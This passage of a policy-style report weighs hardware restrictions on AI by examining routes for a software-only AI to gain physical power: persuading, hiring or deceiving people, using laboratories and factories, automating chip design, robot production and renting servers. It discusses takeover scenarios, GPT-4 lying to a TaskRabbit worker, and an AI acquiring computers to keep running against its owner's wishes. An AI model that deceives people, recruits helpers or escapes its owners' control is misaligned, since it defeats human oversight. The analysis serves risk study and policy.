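In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a partner, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. To motivate the human persuaders, the researchers offered most groups prizes of up to £1,000.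 The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
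| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. For the groups of human persuaders, the figure was between 24% and 34%.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume rather than from any special insight into human weakness. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The results suggest limiting how much and how fast an AI may write to people, a safeguard that no hardware restriction includes.

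In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. Compared with the control, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

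These experiments tested much easier persuasion than a dangerous plan would require. The participants had volunteered to talk to a stranger for pay, and the donors gave away part of a one-pound bonus. To get a safety system disabled, an AI would have to persuade a particular engineer to risk a career or a prison sentence, possibly while colleagues argued against it. It would also have to reach the engineer through platforms that check accounts.

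On the other hand, an AI that can approach thousands of engineers needs only one of them to agree. The experiments also cannot show what months of daily conversation would do, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated contact as an open question. Some anecdotal evidence appears in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page says that when OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, many of them demanded it back, although the model hadn't been trying to win supporters.

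### Paid and deceived workers

The supplement argues that an AI could get physical help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking them, and compares this to crime bosses running their businesses from prison. It gives two early examples of language models bringing people together. In one, models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of something a language model had written. The parade is weak evidence about recruitment, since no AI was trying to gather a crowd, but it shows that people will travel somewhere because of a false text without checking who wrote it.

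The best-known case of an AI enlisting a worker is from 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* described a test by the Alignment Research Center. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had set up the exercise and helped GPT-4 with it.

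In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office at a loss. It could ask staff of Andon Labs, the partner firm, to restock the shelves. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, goes further by letting people offer themselves for hire by AI agents. Reece Rogers tried it for Wired in *I Tried RentAHuman, Where AI Agents Hired Me to Hype Their AI Startups*, and the work was largely publicity for AI companies.

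All of these were demonstrations or publicity. People had arranged for the agents to deal with workers, and none of the agents hired anyone for a purpose of its own. But delivery and taxi apps routinely direct drivers, so a worker who gets an instruction from a program has no particular reason to be suspicious.

When an AI hires someone to run an errand, the AI supplies the plan and instructions, and the worker supplies a body, some common sense and access to places. The AI also needs money and an account in somebody's name, and it has to find out whether the worker did the job properly. Larger plans are harder to hide. An AI could split a job into harmless-looking pieces so that no worker understood the whole, but somebody would still have to put the pieces together, and that person would see more.

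How much protection this gives depends on how many people the AI's plan would require. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and nobody could secretly recruit that many. But a single act of sabotage might require only one person, and none of the three bans would prevent it.

### Laboratories

Skilled work is harder to direct from a distance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice turns beginners into competent laboratory workers. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best language models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

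The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no teacher or written procedures.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and their success rate was higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

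One reason for the failures was that the models often gave people wrong genetic sequences and the wrong materials, which a beginner is unlikely to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because much laboratory skill is easier to copy from a video than from a description. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without models became more convinced that they would have helped.

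So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit could therefore be modest or absent, but it probably isn't huge.

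The trial used models from mid-2025, several generations older than those that solved Zero Energy. The participants were novices, whereas a trained technician could spot bad advice and ask better questions. These limits suggest that the trial understates what AI help could do now. The organisers did make the task easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, which somebody working for a rogue AI would have to find. The participants also decided when to consult the models, so the trial did not test an AI that watches through a camera and corrects each movement. The trial is good evidence that a 2025 chatbot didn't give beginners a virologist's skills, but it is weak evidence about what an experienced biologist could do with a current model.

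Machines can supply some of the skill that beginners lack. A *cloud laboratory* is an automated laboratory that runs experiments ordered over the internet. Language models have already directed similar equipment. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that read the instruments' documentation, wrote the code for a liquid-handling robot and carried out two well-known types of chemical reaction. The model made the decisions, but people moved the sample plates between machines.

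*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a later, much larger project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next, and reduced the cost of making a test protein by 40%. People still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures.

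Both projects were demonstrations on harmless problems. They are evidence that a model can run a long series of experiments when the equipment's owner wants it to. Neither project involved an AI opening its own account at a commercial laboratory, paying for the work and collecting the product. A cloud laboratory is also limited by its instruments, its staff can screen orders, and somebody has to take the product out of the building.

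A strict operating ban would have stopped the protein project, which is a real cost, because cheaper proteins are useful to nearly every biologist.

### Other people's factories and machines

A contract manufacturer makes things to a customer's design. An AI that uses one supplies a design file and an order, and the factory supplies the machines, materials and trained workers. The antenna project described earlier had produced only the file.

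Ordering a standard circuit board is easy, but getting a new machine with moving parts made is much harder because it usually needs testing and redesign, as the brick robots did. Somebody also has to receive the parcels and put the parts together. An AI could order ten thousand circuit boards and still rely on the factory, its suppliers and the power company for the next ten thousand. Any ban on such orders would depend mostly on the manufacturer finding out who or what the customer is.

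An AI can also use machines that are already running. The computers that control industrial equipment such as pumps and valves are called *operational technology*. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on such a system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower had no defenders and gave the model its initial access.

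A real plant has operators who may notice that something is wrong and can often switch to manual control. Its machines can also do only what they were designed to do. Someone who takes over a pumping station can flood a street or cut off the water, but cannot use the pumps to make chips. Break-ins of this kind are therefore much better suited to destroying things than to building them. They could cause a serious disaster, but they would do almost nothing to make an AI less dependent on people.

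General-purpose robots would be more useful to a software-only AI. The supplement claims that software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. Cotra agrees, while Lee thinks the opposite. It also says that a sufficiently capable AI could get hold of robots by hacking or deceiving people, and that companies might put their AIs in charge of whole fleets. If Lee is right about repairs, stolen robots would soon stop working without the people who maintain them. But the longer AI takes to become dangerous, the more robots there will be to take over. A ban on AI-controlled robots doesn't reduce that number if people keep buying robots for themselves, so securing those robots matters as much as the ban.

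### A few helpers and a laboratory

All of these routes leave the AI dependent on people to keep the power stations and factories running. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could escape that dependence with very little help. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes his 2022 version of the scenario, in which the AI sends genetic sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix what arrives. The mixture forms a tiny, primitive factory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and eventually kill everyone at once.

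Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound, a method such an AI should be able to use even if it finds nothing better. The supplement to his book with Soares makes the more cautious claims that a superintelligent AI plausibly wouldn't need robots at all, and that "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" might be enough. That passage doesn't specify what the assistants would make.

If Yudkowsky is right, a hardware restriction would give very little protection against a superintelligence. The AI would break the building ban by designing and ordering the molecules, but each order would look small and ordinary. It would not need to take over a robot or a fab. The argument that the AI depends on human workers would also fail, because the new machines could replace them.

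The helper has almost nothing to do in this plan, so the difficulty lies mostly in the design. The molecules must assemble themselves into a working machine with few or no trial runs. That machine must then be able to build better ones, which must obtain their own materials and energy outside the laboratory. The Hong trial has little bearing on this version, since anyone can mix two liquids. It is more relevant to the version in the supplement, where the assistants might have to do real laboratory work, although trained assistants would do better than undergraduates.

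Living cells are the best argument that something like this is possible. A bacterium is a microscopic machine that copies itself from common materials and builds proteins from genetic instructions. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, used such examples to argue that people could eventually build machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, including materials that no organism makes.

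The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley made the best-known objections to machines that place individual atoms. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he argued that such a machine would need many tiny manipulators to control everything around the point where a bond forms. These would not fit, because they are made of atoms too. The atoms being placed would also stick to the manipulators, so the machine could not release them.

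Drexler replied, in a 2003 exchange in Chemical & Engineering News, that his designs didn't need such fingers and that enzymes already join molecules precisely without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce things like steel or a silicon crystal. This seems to be the real difficulty for the diamond-like machines that Yudkowsky describes. Someone designing a machine that works like a cell can draw on four billion years of working examples, but the machine would share many of a cell's limits. A different kind of machine might escape those limits, but nobody has a working example to start from.

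*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by the US National Research Council, did not rule out molecular manufacturing. It found that theory could not reliably predict how fast such systems would work or how many errors they would make, and it called for experiments. Biologists have since become much better at designing proteins, but designing a protein that folds as intended is still very far from designing a factory that builds another factory.

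Nintil also suspects that scenarios with overnight nanotechnology run into physical limits that their writers haven't examined closely enough. A common reply is that people cannot foresee what a much more intelligent mind would invent, just as nobody in the tenth century could have foreseen air conditioning. Nintil answers that this comparison works only because people in the tenth century didn't know the relevant physics, whereas people today roughly do. This answer is reasonable but perhaps incomplete, since engineers who know all the relevant laws still fail to predict each other's inventions.

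The weakest part of Yudkowsky's scenario is probably its assumption that the AI needs no trial and error. An AI that could get the whole design right without experiments would need only one unwitting helper, but one that had to learn from thousands of failed experiments would need a research programme, with a budget, staff, equipment and repeated orders over months or years. The partly biological machines that Cotra imagined would come out of such laboratory research. Laboratories and suppliers would have many more chances to notice a programme like this than to notice a single delivery.

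Nintil's main argument is that a software-only AI would be dangerous even without nanotechnology. The essay assumes that molecular machines can do no more than biology already does, that the AI is no better at manipulation than the most skilled human con artist, that it cannot greatly improve itself, and that someone has given it a destructive goal. Nintil thinks speed, memory and better planning would still make such an AI dangerous because it would operate in a connected society, where it could rent computers fairly anonymously and pass for a person online. By contrast, a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. Nintil expects the AI to begin with hacking, bribery and impersonation, and thinks it would eventually have to find a way to give orders to people and plausibly to build robots.

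## How AI could speed up the making of chips and robots

If companies let an AI design and build hardware, it could get access to robots without hacking or bribery. It could also help the companies make more and better chips, which could then run more and better AI to help make the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

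### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits this process into three feedback loops that could run separately or together. Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper.

In the *software loop*, AI systems do the research that the technical staff of AI companies do now. They improve the training methods, the data and everything else about AI apart from the chips, so the same chips can run AI that is more capable or cheaper. The main delay is training a leading model, which takes about three months. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training take much less time.

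In the *chip technology loop*, AI takes over the thinking at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The same number of fabs can then produce better chips. A fab can start printing a new design within weeks, but fitting it with new technology takes months. Replacing the world's stock of chips takes longer still. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from them has been doubling roughly every 12 months.

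In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the fabs. This produces more chips and more fabs. The loop has the longest delay because a new fab takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate software research first, because they can watch their own staff at work and generate their own training data. Chip research would probably take longer to automate, because chip researchers work outside these companies, rely heavily on tacit knowledge and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Production would probably come last, because it needs advanced robots and robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI.

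### When a loop speeds up

Better AI makes research faster, but the next improvement is usually harder to find, so a feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a test for which effect is stronger. It defines *r* as the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. 200 people working for a year count as twice as much effort as 100 people working for a year. Progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1.

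Each doubling of the total research effort takes twice as much work as the one before. Once AI does all the research, it completes the next doubling in the same time as the last if its capability has exactly doubled in the meantime. If its capability has more than doubled, it finishes sooner, and the doubling after that is quicker again.

The pace of progress depends heavily on *r*. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the next two take 6 and 3 months. If *r* is 1.2, they take about 10½ and 9 months, and if *r* is 0.8, they take about 14 and 16 months. With an *r* of 1.2, progress accelerates, but for the first few years it would be hard to tell from steady progress. In practice, *r* would fall as the technology approached its physical limits.

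For software, estimates of *r* are close to the dividing line. Past gains in efficiency give an *r* of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for finding the best plan under fixed limits) and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and colleagues cite an overall estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which accounts for new abilities and the shortage of computers for experiments. They put the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, which seems fair given such a wide range.

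Research has produced larger gains in chips. Each doubling of the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Figures in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, give nearly the same ratio. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold, or about twenty doublings.

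AI would greatly increase the amount of thinking that goes into this research but not the number of laboratories, so Davidson and colleagues lower *r* from 5 to about 3. They then double it, because better chips can both run more AIs and train smarter ones, and lower it to about 4, because the easiest discoveries are made first. The doubling is the least certain of these steps, but the loop would pass the test without it. After allowing for the view of some experts that today's chip technology is near its fundamental limits, they put the probability of acceleration at about 65%.

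The chip production loop passes almost by definition. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which makes *r* about 1, and better robots raise it further. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, though innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. Davidson and colleagues give this loop about an 80% chance of passing. They add the *r* values of loops that run together, which raises the chance to about 75% for software and chip technology combined and about 90% for all three loops.

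All these odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also objects that the usual models let any number of researchers work in parallel. A million AI researchers help only if the work can be split into a million useful tasks whose results fit back together. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on compute and training data as other factors that could slow software progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts disagree on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off, and that new data may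 not settle the question.

A newer model points towards acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field of research helps the others, and how a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and only 5% of the work in other sectors automated, growth became infinite within six years, which is impossible in a real economy. In this model, a hardware restriction that let AI do even 5% of the work outside software would not prevent explosive growth.

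### Which loops the bans would cut

The estimates below measure room for growth in *effective compute*, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. Software that needs half as much computing for the same result doubles effective compute.

| Loop | Odds that it accelerates alone | Growth possible before physical limits | Bans that would cut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | About a trillion-fold | None |
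| Chip technology | About 65% | About a million-fold | Building; also operating, where AI runs the laboratory tests |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth | Operating and building; also acquisition, where AI buys the equipment |

None of the three bans would stop the software loop. An AI can rewrite its successor's training code without designing or buying equipment, or operating any machine except the computer it runs on. An acquisition ban would stop it from renting more computers for its experiments, which could slow the loop, but the loop doesn't depend on getting more chips.

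Software also has the most room to improve, by a factor of a trillion according to Davidson and colleagues, although that figure is very uncertain. A factor of about 100,000 would only make AI training as efficient as human learning. The rest is a guess about how far software could go beyond the brain.

By these estimates, a complete ban on AI in chip research and production would lower the odds of accelerating progress from about 90% to about 50%. That is a large reduction for a measure that would not restrict AI companies' main business, but it is rough because both figures are guesses.

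How useful the restriction is therefore depends on how far AI can advance through software alone. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which software and chip technology are too weak to cause acceleration, and progress speeds up only after robots start building fabs. A hardware restriction would work well there, because it would block the feedback loop that drives the acceleration, and governments would have years to impose it. In their rapid scenario, software improves a million-fold or more within months, before anyone could finish a new fab. A restriction would not stop that, but it could still help afterwards by keeping a much more capable AI away from factories.

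With only the software loop, power might also become more concentrated. Whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion, and Davidson and colleagues think this could be a single company. An explosion that needed new chips would give some influence to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed robots and fabs would involve much of the world's industry. The restriction would rule out these explosions, in which more countries have influence, though it wouldn't cause a software explosion.

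AI can also speed up chip production by earning money to buy more chips. 80,000 Hours reports that leading AI companies' computing power has been growing three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. The companies spend the revenue on more chips, then use those chips to run more AI and earn more revenue. People design the chips, order them and run the fabs, so none of the three bans applies.

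### What AI does in chip design now

The chip technology loop has already started, although people still do much of the work. Distinguishing between a design, a verified design and a manufactured chip helps show how far it has got. A *design* is a set of files. Engineers decide what the chip should do, describe its circuits in code, and turn the code into a layout. A *verified design* has passed simulated tests of whether it works as intended. A *manufactured chip* is a piece of silicon that someone can switch on. Many teams also test a design on an FPGA, a ready-made chip that they can rewire to behave like the new one. This shows that the logic works in real electronics, but the finished chip's speed and power use remain estimates.

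*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading chip to market at well over $400 million, with hundreds of engineers working for 18 to 36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the cost, because a software update can't repair a mistake in silicon.

Researchers first applied AI to single steps of this process. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped pre-training, in which the system learns from earlier layouts. Even if Google's claims are right, AlphaChip only arranged circuits that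 engineers had already designed.

The main suppliers of design software added similar tools in the early 2020s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Cadence and Synopsys announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of designs with these tools. Newer agents can run several design programs in turn, read the results, change the design and try again. Engineers still decide what the chip does and how it works.

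The *Design Conductor* project gave an agent more of the job. Krishna and his colleagues at the start-up Verkor wrote a 219-word specification for a simple processor, and the agent produced complete layouts for several versions in 12 hours. It ran test programs on the simulated processor and on a trusted simulator, and investigated whenever the results differed. In one case, it found that the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out instructions it should have skipped.

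The best version of the processor reached 1.48 GHz in simulation, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and was about as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. The agent made odd mistakes, such as reasoning that fewer lines of code would give a faster circuit. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such systems. They also reported no particular difficulty with much larger designs. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* is more doubtful about larger designs, because the computing an agent needs grows faster than the complexity of the chip.

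Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying models had been trained on free designs of similar processors. That objection applies less to Verkor's next project. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) asked a newer version of the agent for a chip that speeds up language models with a memory-saving method Google had announced shortly before. They knew of no existing hardware for the method. The agent worked for about 80 hours from the research paper, an existing software version of the method and a short brief, and produced a layout for an FPGA with 5,129 arithmetic units.

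Verification was again the hard part. Without enough simulation servers, the agent could test the design with a complete language model only on very short texts. The Verkor team also found that human review was now the main bottleneck. A company under pressure will be tempted to review less, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch a dangerous design.

Another start-up, Architect Labs, announced in August 2026 that two people had written the specification for an AI chip called Redwood and that its AI system had designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The company also claimed that Redwood outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and similar devices, but this claim is based on a projection. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives measured speeds of 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) a second for Redwood on an FPGA and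 28 for a Jetson. Redwood is projected to reach 49 on half the power if a fab makes it, and Architect Labs plans to have TSMC do so.

The company also used a language model running on Redwood to find several improvements to the chip's own operations. This is a small working version of the chip technology loop, although the report rightly calls it much narrower than what people usually mean by AI improving itself.

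Architect Labs has since claimed a new processor architecture, Frostbite. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor core, or 3.83 times on tasks without AI tuning. These figures also come from tests before manufacture.

OpenAI's engineers used the company's coding agent throughout the design of Jalapeño, a chip that has since been manufactured. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says the team went from the first circuit code to tape-out in nine months, when 18 months to two years used to be normal. The engineers directed the work, and Ho stresses that AI made them faster without replacing them. No second team designed the same chip without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the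 time saved was due to the agent and how much to the team's talent.

The designs from the most autonomous projects have not yet been manufactured, and people directed the one project whose design was. This could change quickly, since a fab will manufacture an agent's layout as readily as an engineer's. But faster design shortens only part of the loop. Krishna and colleagues expect the most complex designs to take three to six months instead of 18 to 36, but the fab would still need months to make the chips, and replacing the world's stock would still take about a year. These projects also leave out the slower research at TSMC and ASML that improves how fabs make chips.

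A ban on AI designing hardware would probably have been easy to accept in 2020, but it could now block methods that chip companies are competing to adopt.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

The chip production loop needs machines that can do physical work. If robots could build robot factories, the whole physical economy might grow in the same self-reinforcing way. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, divides this growth into three stages: human labour directed by AI, robot factories that need no people, and nanotechnology.

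At first, people would keep doing the physical work and AI would tell them how. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone while an AI advises on each task and coordinates the whole site. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive, better organisation would triple the output of firms, and office workers who moved to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. These factors multiply to twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten.

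A tenfold increase looks too high. The factors probably overlap, since a well-run firm is partly one whose workers are productive. They also leave out the limits of existing machines. A steelworks, for example, can't pour ten times as much steel just because its staff work better. But even a doubling would be enormous by historical standards, and it wouldn't require robots. As with the brick robots, only the building ban could apply, and only where the AI designed or ordered equipment.

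In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year, with today's physical technology but plentiful AI to run it. One of its two methods starts from the fact that American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines. If all of that added value went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks good AI management could cut this to a year or less. The robots would then improve with experience, and Forethought expects their growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in their number.

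The last stage is nanotechnology, which faces the same difficulties as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Forethought cites fruit flies and rats as evidence of how fast complex things can copy themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought admits that fruit flies may be too weak and simple to be a good model for machines that have to rebuild an economy.

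In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used better data to reach a similar figure for robot factories. His data came from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. He calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if machines did the work and most of the output went into more machines. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

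Today's economy grows much more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories would have no one to staff the new ones, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. With robot workers, further investment would keep yielding returns. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on new science, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the result, because they make up a small part of total output.

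Binder's argument assumes AI that can do any cognitive job and can therefore, he argues, control a robot. Lee's doubts about robot bodies apply here. Binder answers that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery, so the bodies are good enough if the controller is. This is a strong argument that robots can be skilled enough, but it doesn't show how long they would last. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours of work. A robot that wore out sooner would never earn back its price.

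Another objection is that machines may never do every job. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had lost a job could do the remaining tasks. This argument depends on people being able to move to where the work is, so it is weaker for Lee's repair jobs, which are scattered and often need training.

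Most economists don't expect explosive growth, and 80,000 Hours notes that financial markets don't seem to either. Much of the disagreement is about whether robots will be able to fully replace workers. Economists usually model AI as a tool that helps workers, but models in which robots fully replace them almost always produce explosive growth. The sceptics may well be right that such robots are far off, but their growth forecasts offer little reassurance if they are wrong about that.

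### How fast factories can build robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected figures on actual robots for Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |
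| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |

The average doubling time across all these types is about three years. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 1 million takes about six doublings, which would take 18 years at that rate. It would take six years if production doubled every year, the rate in the estimates for a fully automated economy, and three years at the recent rate for humanoids. These calculations aren't forecasts, but they show that much of the disagreement about robots is about the doubling time.

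Neither end of that range is a good guide. The three-year average includes robotic arms, a mature product that factories have bought in large numbers since the 1990s. The six-month figure is for humanoids, whose numbers started from almost nothing. Most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if humanoid robots suddenly became useful. They looked at past emergencies, such as the Second World War, when annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by between 1.4 and 2.2. Even with money and urgency, though, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

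Building factories is one source of delay in making robots. A new plant takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car maker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and the car industry already has more floor space than that.

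Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision gears. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, so each main joint of a robot needs a *reducer*, a set of gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. If all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times current output. The supply of a second type of reducer sets the same limit. If humanoid production keeps doubling every six months, as it has recently, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

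80,000 Hours estimates that converted car factories might make between 100 million and a billion robots a year. The factories may have enough floor space, but there aren't enough of the gears called reducers to build that many. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, since Tesla's current robot has about 50 motorised joints in each hand. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

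If such a surge began at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. That is far faster than the 18 years calculated above. Software can still spread much faster, because a company can copy it onto every available computer as soon as it works.

Physical limits also slow the start of Binder's industrial explosion. The first robot factories would have to compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, so he expects the economy's output to take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. Yearly doubling is the growth rate of an economy that is already automated, so it would be a mistake to assume it for the first decade. Fab capacity would probably grow even more slowly.

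None of Denain and Rivière's figures depends on AI designing or building anything. Their estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and mostly leave aside robots that build robots. A ban on AI building hardware would therefore do little to slow production of the first few million humanoids. A ban on AI operating hardware could slow it far more, because few firms would buy a humanoid worker that no AI was allowed to control.

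## How an AI system could acquire computers

An AI agent with an account and some money could rent a computer in minutes, whereas robots will take years to build in large numbers. A software-only system would also need computers before any other hardware. An owner can stop a program by switching off the machine it runs on, so an AI trying to keep running against its owner's wishes would need a machine that the owner doesn't control. More computers would also let it run more copies of itself, each of which could earn money, break into networks or talk to people.

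Renting a server blurs the line between software and hardware. The cloud firm's staff look after the building, electricity and repairs, and the customer gains the use of a real machine without taking possession of it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), which presents software agents that buy their own servers, describes this as acquiring "physical infrastructure through a commercial market".

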